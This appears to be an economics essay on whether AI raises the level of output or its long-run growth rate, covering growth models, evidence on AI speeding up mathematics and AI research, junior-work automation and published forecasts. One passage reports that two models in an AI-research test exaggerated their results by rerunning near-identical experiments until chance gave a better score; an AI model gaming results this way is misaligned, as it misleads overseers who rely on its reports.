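*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls such severely diminishing returns empirically questionable, and concludes that the spread of research over more products is not the main reason larger populations haven't brought faster economic growth. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues take the first route by capping how fast any product can improve, after Trammell and Charles Jones pointed out the problem to them.

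### Does constant growth need an exact parameter value?

Critics of fully endogenous growth also object that it requires φ to equal exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If φ is 0.99, the extra growth from a boost to research eventually fades, and if φ is 1.01, growth keeps accelerating even with a constant number of researchers.

Pietro Peretto replied with a model in 2018 and another, written with Massari, in 2025. Trammell thinks both avoid this objection. In the 2018 model, growth would explode under most parameter values if the range of products were fixed. New products prevent this by spreading research more thinly, so constant growth no longer depends on one exact value. But the gain from stopping new products becomes even larger, which makes the problem of excess variety worse.

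When φ is close to 1, a boost to growth fades very slowly, so over a few decades it hardly matters whether φ is exactly 1. Measurements for the whole economy are a better argument against φ = 1, because they put φ far below 1.

### If technology grows by constant amounts

Both theories try to explain growth at a constant percentage rate. Thomas Philippon's 2022 paper *Additive Growth* argues that TFP doesn't grow that way. Philippon finds that TFP has risen by a roughly constant amount each year in the United States since the Second World War, and in many other countries, so its percentage growth has slowed. The yearly amount changes only rarely.

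Suppose TFP starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 a year. It grows 1% in the first year, 0.67% after 50 years and 0.5% after a century. Now let AI double the yearly amount to 0.02 for good:

| Years after the change | Old growth rate | New growth rate | TFP above old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 2.00% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.67% | 1.00% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.67% | 50% |
| In the end | 0% | 0% | 100% |

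In percentage terms, the change is a level effect that eventually doubles TFP, though it looks like a growth-rate effect on an ordinary graph because the line becomes permanently steeper. A growth-rate effect would require the amount TFP gains each year to keep growing by a constant percentage, which on Philippon's account it hasn't done before.

The available data make it hard to tell whether total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. If TFP doubles over 70 years, at the halfway point it is 1.5 times its starting level under constant-amount growth and 1.41 times under constant-percentage growth, a difference of 6%. The slowdown in US productivity growth since the early 1970s favours constant amounts, but a single lasting drop in the percentage rate could look similar.

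Even if growth is additive, research has become less productive. Its productivity fell by a factor of 41 when measured by percentage growth in TFP. TFP roughly tripled over the same period, so research productivity measured by the amount added to TFP fell by a factor of about 14. Doubling research would therefore probably not double the yearly increase in TFP for long.

### The same boost under each theory

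Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive, once and for all, while people still do some essential research.

| Theory | Growth | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 for the whole economy | Doubles and stays there | The gap to the old path widens forever |
| Semi-endogenous, φ = −2 | Doubles, then returns to its old rate | Technology 26% higher |
| New products replace exhausted ones | Returns to its old rate | Twice as many products, consumption 26% higher |
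| Products already improve at almost their maximum rate | Changes little for each product | A higher level of output from more variety |
| Constant yearly amounts, if the amount doubles for good | Doubles, then falls toward zero | TFP approaches twice its old path |

The third row follows from the formulas of Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues. Their model has fully endogenous growth, yet the boost raises only the level of output, not its long-run growth rate, because cheaper research leads to new products until research per product returns to its original level. The gain is 26% in both models only by a coincidence of the parameters.

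The result changes if AI helps with only one kind of research. In the calibration by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, a 10% subsidy for improving existing products raises long-run growth by almost 0.5 percentage points, while a 10% subsidy for inventing new ones lowers it by 0.43 points, because more competition makes improvements less profitable. By the same formula, AI that halved the cost of improving existing products, but not of inventing new ones, would permanently raise growth from 2% to about 6.4%, unless products reached their maximum rate of improvement first. The calibration is meant as an illustration and leaves out the possibility that new inventions help other firms, so the actual effects could differ in size and even in sign.

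## Is AI speeding up research, and by a fixed or a rising amount?

When φ is below 1, a one-time boost to research raises growth only temporarily. Even if AI has doubled each researcher's output, long-run growth depends on whether that boost keeps rising. In the running example (φ = −2), research input grows 3% a year, and doubling it raises technology growth from 1% to 2% at first. Keeping growth at 2% requires research input to grow 6% a year. If the number of researchers still grows 3% a year, AI would have to multiply each researcher's output by about 4 after 25 years, 9 after 50 and 40 after a century, including the initial doubling.

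Economists can tell whether AI's boost to research is fixed or rising only by measuring it several times, in enough fields to matter for the whole economy. Nobody has done that yet. The best evidence comes from mathematics and AI research itself.

### Mathematics

The clearest speed-up is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, so the pace is at least 60 times the earlier average. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

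The solutions are also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes results on 372 open problems, which OpenAI released in October after giving a model about 4,000 to try. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The paper puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000, far less than a mathematician's yearly salary.

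But these counts can't show whether the boost is rising. Famous open problems are a backlog that built up over decades or centuries. If AI kept solving 32 every six months, it would finish the other 68 on djbinder's list in about 13 months, and the count would then drop to zero however capable AI had become.

### Why most research is harder to speed up

Most researchers need experiments, though mathematicians need almost none. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is about 0.5, as in Benjamin Jones's 2025 analysis, experiments limit how much research speeds up when AI does the other tasks faster.

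Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on work AI can do, such as reading papers and analysing data, and half on experiments that AI doesn't improve. In the first column of results, which uses Benjamin Jones's formula, the laboratory can spend what it saves on more experiments. In the second, the number of experiments can't rise, perhaps because patients or hours of telescope time are limited.

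| AI's productivity at its half of the work | Research output if experiments can expand | Research output if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times | 2 times |

A laboratory could therefore truthfully report that AI analyses its data a hundred times faster, and still produce only twice as much research.

Shortening the time it takes to develop new technology raises the level of technology once but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials, and AI reduces the other four years to nothing. If companies run as many trials a year as before, every new drug arrives four years earlier, but no more drugs arrive each year. If medical technology improves 1% a year, it ends up about 4% above its old path.

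### Laboratory science and drug discovery

The evidence from these fields is thinner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews several studies. The largest, by Hao and colleagues, covers natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%.

If AI tripled every scientist's useful output once, the level of technology would eventually be about 45% higher with φ at −2. Tripling is almost certainly an overestimate of these tools' effect. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, and three times as many papers needn't contain three times as many ideas.

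AI doesn't always narrow research. Hill and Stein find that after the release of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research shifted toward proteins whose structures were previously unknown. In drug discovery, studies by Lou and Wu and by Tranchero find that AI helps most with moderately novel drugs, and in firms with enough expertise to weed out false leads. Expert judgment therefore remains a bottleneck even before the trials begin.

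AI may also change what firms choose to study. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, firms can combine similar ideas, which is easier, or distant ones, which more often fail but bring larger advances. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms at first try combining more distant ideas. Beyond some point they can return to incremental work, because competitors with the same AI would soon replace any breakthrough, ending its profits early. Knowledge may still grow faster because innovations come more often, but in some simulations its growth eventually slows.

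This happens even though the model has no weak links between research tasks (σ is 1), so bottlenecks and incentives are separate reasons why more automation might yield less than expected. But the direction isn't settled, because the order is reversed in two models by Joshua Gans, where weak AI favours incremental work and only very capable AI encourages bolder research.

### AI research

AI researchers need experiments too, since they have to train models to test their ideas. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

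Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

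The estimate is not very robust. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and points on it aren't necessarily proportional to economic value.

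Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October it reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It credited one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview reported by The News International in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report is stronger evidence than the interview because it rests on measurements, though things may have changed in the few weeks between them.

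If METR is roughly right, how much faster must Anthropic's researchers be working? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this in three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (This assumes that they supplied half to two thirds of earlier progress.) Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
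2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, researchers' effective labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI must therefore help more now than when the acceleration began, and Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold boost. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

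The second step depends heavily on σ. The table shows how much labour must rise if λ is 1 and experiments initially have half the weight.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | σ = 1 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 4 times | 5.4 times | Needs unlimited labour |
| 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times | 12 times | Impossible |
| 3 times as fast | 9 times | 26 times | Impossible |

METR's central estimate, if correct, is hard to reconcile with the σ of 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses for research in general. Either computing power limits AI research less than experiments limit other sciences, or AI also helps researchers choose better experiments and run them with less computing power. But if the true speed-up is 1.4, a σ of 0.5 would be consistent with a boost to labour of 4 to 9 times.

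### Is the boost to AI research rising?

A fixed boost should fade much faster in AI research than in the economy as a whole, because the field's inputs grow so quickly. Suppose research input doubles every year and a fixed boost from AI initially doubles the pace of progress. After a year, the pace would be only 1.33 times normal, by the formula for fading growth. So if progress stayed twice as fast all year, AI's boost must have kept growing.

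METR's estimate isn't precise enough to establish this. A fixed boost that tripled the pace at first and faded to 1.5 times normal by the end of the year would also average twice the normal pace.

Longer-term trends don't settle the question either. Epoch AI tested whether progress on four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, and found strong evidence of this for three of them. Two separate straight lines fit those three best, which suggests a single step up to a faster pace. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and not to AI doing research.

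Published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up have risen within months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an estimate of at least 1.5 times from September, a later one of about 1.7, and METR's 1.9. However, the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so these aren't repeated measurements of the same thing. Another Epoch AI project might provide a better record. It rates over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them, and repeating the ratings every year could show whether automation was continuing.

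Cheaper and more plentiful computing power is one reason to expect a rising boost. In *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2024) used computer vision data to estimate how much progress depends on capital, mostly computing. They found that research using AI was more capital-intensive than traditional research. In their growth model, productivity in fields that adopt AI would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as the average of the previous 70 years. The boost can continue because investment keeps giving each researcher more capital.

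That was an early result from one area of AI, and it implies lasting growth only if capital can keep substituting for scarce researchers. METR's near doubling looks similar, but it is in benchmark scores, so it doesn't confirm a forecast about productivity. Economists still disagree about how well computing power can substitute for researchers and vice versa. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and they recommend experiments to get better data.

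### Can AI do research without people?

If AI could do all of AI research, people would no longer limit its pace, but it can't yet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) explains that AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge the results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could do AI research on their own. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After adjusting for slower training, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 didn't improve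 performance at all.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. People then have to check everything, which is slow and limits how much AI can speed up research. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still couldn't match its results, so carrying out an idea was a problem as well as finding one.

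This was a single task, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks look more hopeful because they cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Clune (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, reports that one AI system has produced a whole paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, but that workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

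All of this is consistent with METR's findings. Anthropic's researchers can choose the problems, discard bad results and use AI for the rest, so AI may speed up their work a lot even if it does poorly on its own.

### Research or broad automation?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the focus on research is mistaken. They argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will add more to the economy by doing ordinary work than through R&D.

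US labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and total factor productivity (TFP) grew about 0.8%. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of TFP growth to privately funded research, and a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens implies about the same for public research. Private and public research together therefore account for half of TFP growth but only about 20% of labour productivity growth. The rest of labour productivity growth came from more capital, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more general labour to automate.

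The 20% is probably too low, because growth accounting credits capital with the growth from machines that firms add in response to better technology. With a capital multiplier of 1.5, research accounts for 0.6 percentage points of labour productivity growth instead of 0.4, or nearly a third of the total.

The growth models support Erdil and Barnett more than this accounting does. In the earlier examples, automating the same share of tasks had a much larger effect in production than in research, though there is also much less research work to automate.

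Erdil and Barnett's second argument is about timing: they expect broad automation to come before AI can do all of a scientist's job. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, they judged that only 6 need abstract reasoning alone, and most of the important tasks involve things like preparing samples or planning studies. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs as well.

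The best reply is that AI research is an exception. Its researchers work on computers, can test many ideas quickly and face little regulation. They are also highly paid, by the same companies that build the AI. If AI research were automated early, it could produce the systems that later automate everything else. Growth accounting would record the resulting gain as ordinary automation, even though research had made it possible.

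Events since 2025 favour this reply on timing. Erdil and Barnett expected AI to progress mainly through more computing power, not automated research, but METR finds an acceleration that more computing power doesn't explain. AI has also transformed mathematics before retail work, which fits Erdil and Barnett's own point about reasoning. But their argument about the size of the effect still stands. They accept that fully automated research could add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but claim that the same AI would add more by doing everything else.

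### From new ideas to output

A new idea affects the economy only when people use it to produce something better or more cheaply. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. So although they add a great deal to mathematics, they do not yet raise A, the technology term in the production function.

Suppose mathematics makes up 1% of research costs. If σ is 0.5, unlimited progress in mathematics would raise total research output by about 2%, even if laboratories could spend the savings on other work. If φ is −2, the level of technology would eventually be 0.7% higher. Aaronson would object that advances in mathematics eventually lead to advances in the rest of science, and that people would find practical uses for some of these ideas once they understood them. That is plausible, and if mathematics changes how other fields do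 research, its share of costs understates its importance. But those gains would also depend on laboratory work, trials and manufacturing.

AI research affects economic output more directly, because businesses can use a better model within days of its release. But the model's economic effect depends on which tasks it can take over. If models improve twice as fast but mostly at tasks that AI already does, firms may automate new tasks hardly any faster than before.

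## Could AI raise output now and slow growth later?

AI can affect the level of output and its growth rate in opposite directions. Suppose AI raises output once by 10% but lowers yearly growth from 2% to 1.8%. Output stays above its old path for almost 49 years, then falls further and further below it. Anyone who measured only the first few decades would see a clear gain.

Economists have described several ways AI could raise output now and slow growth later. AI could take over the work that junior people learn from, discard knowledge that researchers would later have needed, make inventions obsolete before they pay off, or move income away from people who save. The most developed argument for permanently slower growth concerns the loss of junior work.

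### How automating junior work could slow growth

Much of what experts know is hard to write down, such as when a standard financial model will give misleading answers. Junior people learn it by working alongside experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) builds a growth model on this idea.

People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them and novices do the rest, so each expert with a project employs N − I novices, a number that must be above 1. Novices end up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. The best experts therefore pass their skill on to several people, while the least skilled can't run a profitable project and pass on nothing. Skill rises from one generation to the next, and in the long run output grows each period by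 the factor

(N − I)^θ

where θ is higher if exceptionally skilled experts are less rare.

When machines take over more of the novices' tasks, output rises at once, partly because machines do these tasks better. The top experts also need fewer novices, and those they no longer hire go to work for less skilled experts, who can now run projects too. But N − I is smaller, so growth is permanently slower. Every novice still has a job, but more of them learn from less skilled experts and later become worse teachers themselves.

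In Ide's numerical example, AI takes over 29% of novices' tasks. If a period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests, growth falls from 2.7% to 0.9% a year. These results are for N = 2.7, I = 1, θ = 0.5 and machines that are twice as productive as novices.

| Years after the change | Output compared with no further automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 10 | 41% higher |
| 20 | 19% higher |
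| 30 | About the same |
| 50 | 30% lower |
| 100 | 70% lower |

These numbers show how the model works and aren't estimates of what AI will do.

Novices would pay to train with a top expert, but they have no money, and lenders won't accept future skill as security. They can pay only by accepting lower wages, which can't go below zero. Top experts therefore ignore part of the value of the training they provide when they decide to replace novices with machines.

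The permanent slowdown also depends on the distribution of skill. Ide assumes that it has a fat upper tail, so people far better than the current best are rare but not vanishingly rare. This lets a constant population sustain constant growth forever, much as φ = 1 does in models of research. If skill follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, percentage growth fades to zero with or without AI. By Ide's formulas, the same automation eventually leaves output about 31% lower than it would otherwise be, which is a level effect.

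### What would reverse the loss

AI might save experts enough time to run more projects. With 29% fewer novices on each project, a top expert would have to run 42% more projects to train as many people as before.

AI would raise growth for good if it let the best experts train more people than before. Ide shows that this can't happen if the time needed to supervise a project is the sum of the times for its tasks. Removing 29% of the novices' tasks then frees at most 29% of the expert's time, and supervising the machines uses up some of that. It can happen if quick tasks shorten the whole project more than proportionally and machines are far more productive than novices. With a moderate version of the first assumption (Ide's parameter η at 0.5), machines in the example would have to be more than eight times as productive as novices.

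In the model, technology that creates new junior tasks also raises growth, and automating tasks that teach novices nothing does not slow it. If AI only makes novices or machines better at what they already do, and experts can't run more projects, the level of output rises once but its long-run growth rate stays the same.

The model also leaves out AI as a teacher. Ide mentions that AI might learn tacit knowledge from many examples and pass it on to anyone who asks. If it could do this well, access to the best experts would no longer limit how fast their skills spread.

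### What entry-level jobs show so far

Young workers have lost ground in the jobs most exposed to AI, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares US workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in the most exposed industries had fallen about 16%, relative to older workers and to other industries. The same calculation gives falls of 15% to 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

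Employment of older workers in these industries also shrank in the earlier episodes, but this time it seems to have held up. That fits a cause specific to junior work somewhat better. But in a second dataset, the relative fall is 12% or only 2%, depending on how Meng and Chen combine the data.

Other studies disagree too. Ide cites work by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who find that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which junior and senior job postings in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that entry-level positions made up only 4.4% of IT-sector postings in South Korea, but adds that it is hard to establish AI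 as the cause.

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, especially at entry level. In an experiment within the survey, managers were much less willing to use AI instead of a new junior employee when the work required judgement. If juniors learn little from the standardised tasks that managers would give to AI, automating those tasks would slow later growth less.

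Even perfect data on how many juniors are hired wouldn't test Ide's mechanism, which depends on whom they work for. So far there are only anecdotes about graduates moving to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. There is better evidence that early placements matter. Ide cites Paul Oyer's finding that economists who enter a weak job market start at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research. Ide also cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which young engineers who sat near experienced coworkers later wrote better code.

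### Knowledge that AI filters out

AI could also slow research by removing too much of what researchers would otherwise read. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI condenses existing knowledge and that only people can turn the result into new ideas. In the model, the refined knowledge that reaches researchers equals the stock of knowledge divided by the level of AI, so better AI passes on a smaller share of it. Researchers are most productive with a moderate amount, because too little leaves them short of material and too much overwhelms them.

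Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways and that later made highways safer. An AI tool specialised in road building might discard research on runways as irrelevant.

The effect of faster AI progress on research productivity depends on how much refined knowledge there is:

- When researchers have too much, stricter filtering helps them.
- When they have somewhat less than the ideal amount, filtering removes more useful knowledge than clutter, so research productivity falls. Mi and colleagues call this middle range the "AI trap".
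- When they have very little, productivity rises again, because the best response to faster AI progress is to expand knowledge by more than AI condenses it.

Yet long-run growth rises in all three cases, even in the trap. On a balanced growth path, the amount of refined knowledge is constant, so the stock of knowledge must grow as fast as AI improves. Technology then grows at m/ν, where m is AI's yearly rate of improvement and ν measures how much knowledge comes with each gain in technology. If ν is 1 and AI progress speeds up from 1% to 1.5% a year, growth does too.

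If research productivity falls by 3% in the process, the economy needs about 55% more researchers to reach the higher growth rate, and they have to come from goods production. In the trap, society therefore gives up output now for faster growth later, the reverse of what happens in Ide's model.

This reassuring result depends on people moving into research. Mi and colleagues calculate the best possible allocation of labour, not the one a market would produce. If the share of people in research stayed fixed, their equations imply that faster AI progress in the trap would eventually end growth. AI would condense knowledge faster than researchers added to it, leaving them with less material and slowing them further.

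The model is purely theoretical and doesn't show which range real research is in. Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists who use AI cover a narrower set of topics is consistent with filtering, but it doesn't show that the neglected topics would have been valuable. The shift toward little-known proteins after AlphaFold2 is evidence against filtering.

### Inventions that become obsolete too soon

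Firms pay for research partly because a successful invention earns profits until a rival replaces it. If AI helps rivals copy or overtake inventions sooner, human research becomes less profitable. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues argue that this could end growth altogether.

Aghion and colleagues model innovation as two steps. A new general technology arrives, and human researchers then invent a product that uses it. In the model, AI increases the average rate at which general technologies arrive, without limit. They conclude that human research then falls to zero, and that growth does too because nobody completes the second step.

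The argument works if each new technology immediately ends the previous inventor's profits. An invention is then worth its yearly profit divided by r + μ, where r is the interest rate and μ is the average number of new technologies per year. With r at 5%, an invention is worth ten years of profit if new technologies arrive every 20 years on average, and less than one year of profit if they arrive every year.

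However, the equations in the appendix assume that the previous inventor keeps earning profits until someone invents the next product, no matter how many new technologies arrive in the meantime. If people stopped doing research, the current product would stay profitable forever, and it would pay to invent a replacement. As μ rises without limit in these equations, human research stays above zero and approaches its level in the appendix's basic model, which has no waiting time between technologies. Growth also stays positive. Growth therefore ends only under the stronger assumption about lost profits.

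Aghion and colleagues mention two ways to avoid this outcome. If machines can also do the second step, growth can become explosive instead. And if raising μ costs money, firms will stop paying for it once too few people are left to make use of new technologies. They add that the second way fails if improving AI becomes almost free. The appendix contains no data on how much AI weakens the reward for research.

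### Income that moves away from savers

If automation lowers wages and workers do most of the saving, the economy may end up with less capital. Trammell and Korinek present a simple version of a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff. In the model, young people work and save half their wages, while old people live off their investments and spend everything. Capital can serve either as equipment or as robots that replace workers.

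Suppose robots are only just worth using and then become 56% more productive. By the model's formulas, output rises 2.5% for one generation, but wages fall 20%, so the young save 20% less. The next generation has less capital to work with, and output settles 10% below where it started. If robots keep improving, output keeps falling, but never below half its original level, so the lasting effect is on the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate.

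The result depends on workers doing the saving. Trammell and Korinek cite Berg and colleagues (2018), who point out that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. Moving income from workers to owners should then raise total saving. Better machines also raise the return on investment, which can encourage people to save more. A government could reverse the loss by subsidising investment or by transferring income from the old to the young.

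Workers' saving could still matter during the transition. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that rapid automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages from which workers save to help finance it. This risk ends once the owners of machines and AI save enough to finance further automation on their own.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) simulates two cases. In the first, automation lowers the long-run capital stock because it displaces many low-skilled workers, makes retraining harder, wears out old capital faster and benefits few owners. In the second, productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader, and automation raises the capital stock. Rough indicators place the US economy near the boundary between the two cases. Since Bayraktar designed the first case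 as a stress test, this mainly means that it is uncertain whether automation would raise or lower the US capital stock.

The effect of a fall in saving depends on how far automation has gone. In the ordinary Solow model it lowers only the level of output, but in a fully automated economy it lowers growth permanently. Wages would then be a negligible part of income, however, so only saving by the owners of the machines would matter.

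## Do published forecasts describe a gain in level or a faster growth rate?

Most published forecasts of AI's economic effect describe a higher level of output by some date, even when they express it in percentage points of yearly growth. Economists often calculate a total gain over about ten years and then divide it by ten. Few forecasts cover a longer period, so most leave open whether the gain continues.

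### What a headline number leaves out

Two economists who expect the same future can forecast different gains if one measures GDP and the other measures total factor productivity (TFP). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a scenario in which AI raises US GDP in 2030 by 8.3% but TFP by only 3.1%. Almost all of the difference comes from a capital stock that is 13.8% larger.

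Yearly averages also don't show how the growth rate changes over time. In the most extreme scenario in the same paper, AI raises TFP by 13.4% by 2030. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool for comparing forecasts, converts this to 2.1 points a year over six years. But by the end of that period, TFP is growing 7.3% a year, compared with 1% without AI.

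Some forecasts give enough figures to work out whether the boost to growth lasts. Moneywise reports a scenario from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over a decade and makes GDP per person about $2,900 higher in 2050. If the extra growth continued until 2050, GDP per person would be about 8% higher, or well over $5,000 even at today's income. The scenario's gain is much smaller than that, so it describes a rise in level and not a lasting increase in the growth rate.

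Collections of forecasts tend to leave out this information. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts by the predicted increase in yearly growth, such as 1.5 percentage points for a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* puts nine estimates on a single chart of US GDP, including some made for the whole world or for 47 countries. The chart shows how far apart the estimates are, but it ends in 2035, and level and growth-rate effects can look the same for that long, as the ten-year example showed.

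### The formula behind the best-known forecasts

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and, separately, Aghion and Bunel estimated AI's effect on TFP with the same formula:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks that would be worth automating within ten years. The last term is labour's share of the value these tasks produce, which is included because the cost saving applies only to labour.

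| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The results differ by a factor of ten, although no input differs by more than a factor of three. Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every input, and the formula multiplies the inputs.

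The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in the cost of one activity raises TFP by that fall times the activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping is 2% of the economy and becomes a quarter cheaper, TFP rises 0.5%. After that, TFP stays higher but doesn't keep rising. Both forecasts are therefore level gains, and dividing them by ten only spreads them over the decade. The MIT Stone Center notes that its annual rate does not apply beyond the chosen period.

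Automating more tasks could sustain the annual rate for only a few decades. If TFP kept gaining 0.68 points a year this way, with the same 40% saving on each task, every task in the economy would be automated after about 33 years, for a total gain of 0.40 × 0.57, or 23%. Further gains would need larger savings on each task, and those would add less and less if output is limited by weak links, the tasks that improve least.

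Neither Acemoglu's figure nor Aghion and Bunel's includes the capital that firms would add in response. With the Solow model's capital multiplier of 1.5, Acemoglu's gain would eventually raise output by about 1%, and Aghion and Bunel's by about 10%.

Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points is the median of a range from 0.07 to 1.24, which includes Acemoglu's result at the low end. Their separate estimate, based on past technological revolutions, is 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for the next decade. In a newspaper article with Xavier Jaravel, they call the median a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on the production of ideas. That omission does make the figure too low, though weak competition among AI companies could reduce the gain. Including research wouldn't necessarily mean that AI raises the growth rate permanently, since a one-time boost to research also raises only the level of technology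 when φ is below 1.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a closely related formula, but they let the share of tasks AI can do, how often people use it and how much it saves grow over time. In their middle scenario, AI can do 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, people use it for those tasks 40% of the time, and each use lowers the logarithm of costs by 0.45. With a labour share of 0.6, TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%, close to the 3.1% from the full model.

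The three scenarios are:

- **Modest:** AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030. GDP is 1.6% higher than without AI and growing 2.4% a year.
- **Substantial:** AI does 12% of tasks. GDP is 8.3% higher and growing 5.4% a year, faster than at the height of the dot-com boom.
- **Extreme:** AI does 30% of tasks, or about half of all cognitive work. GDP is 32% higher and growing 15.4% a year.

Without AI, GDP grows 2% a year. The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

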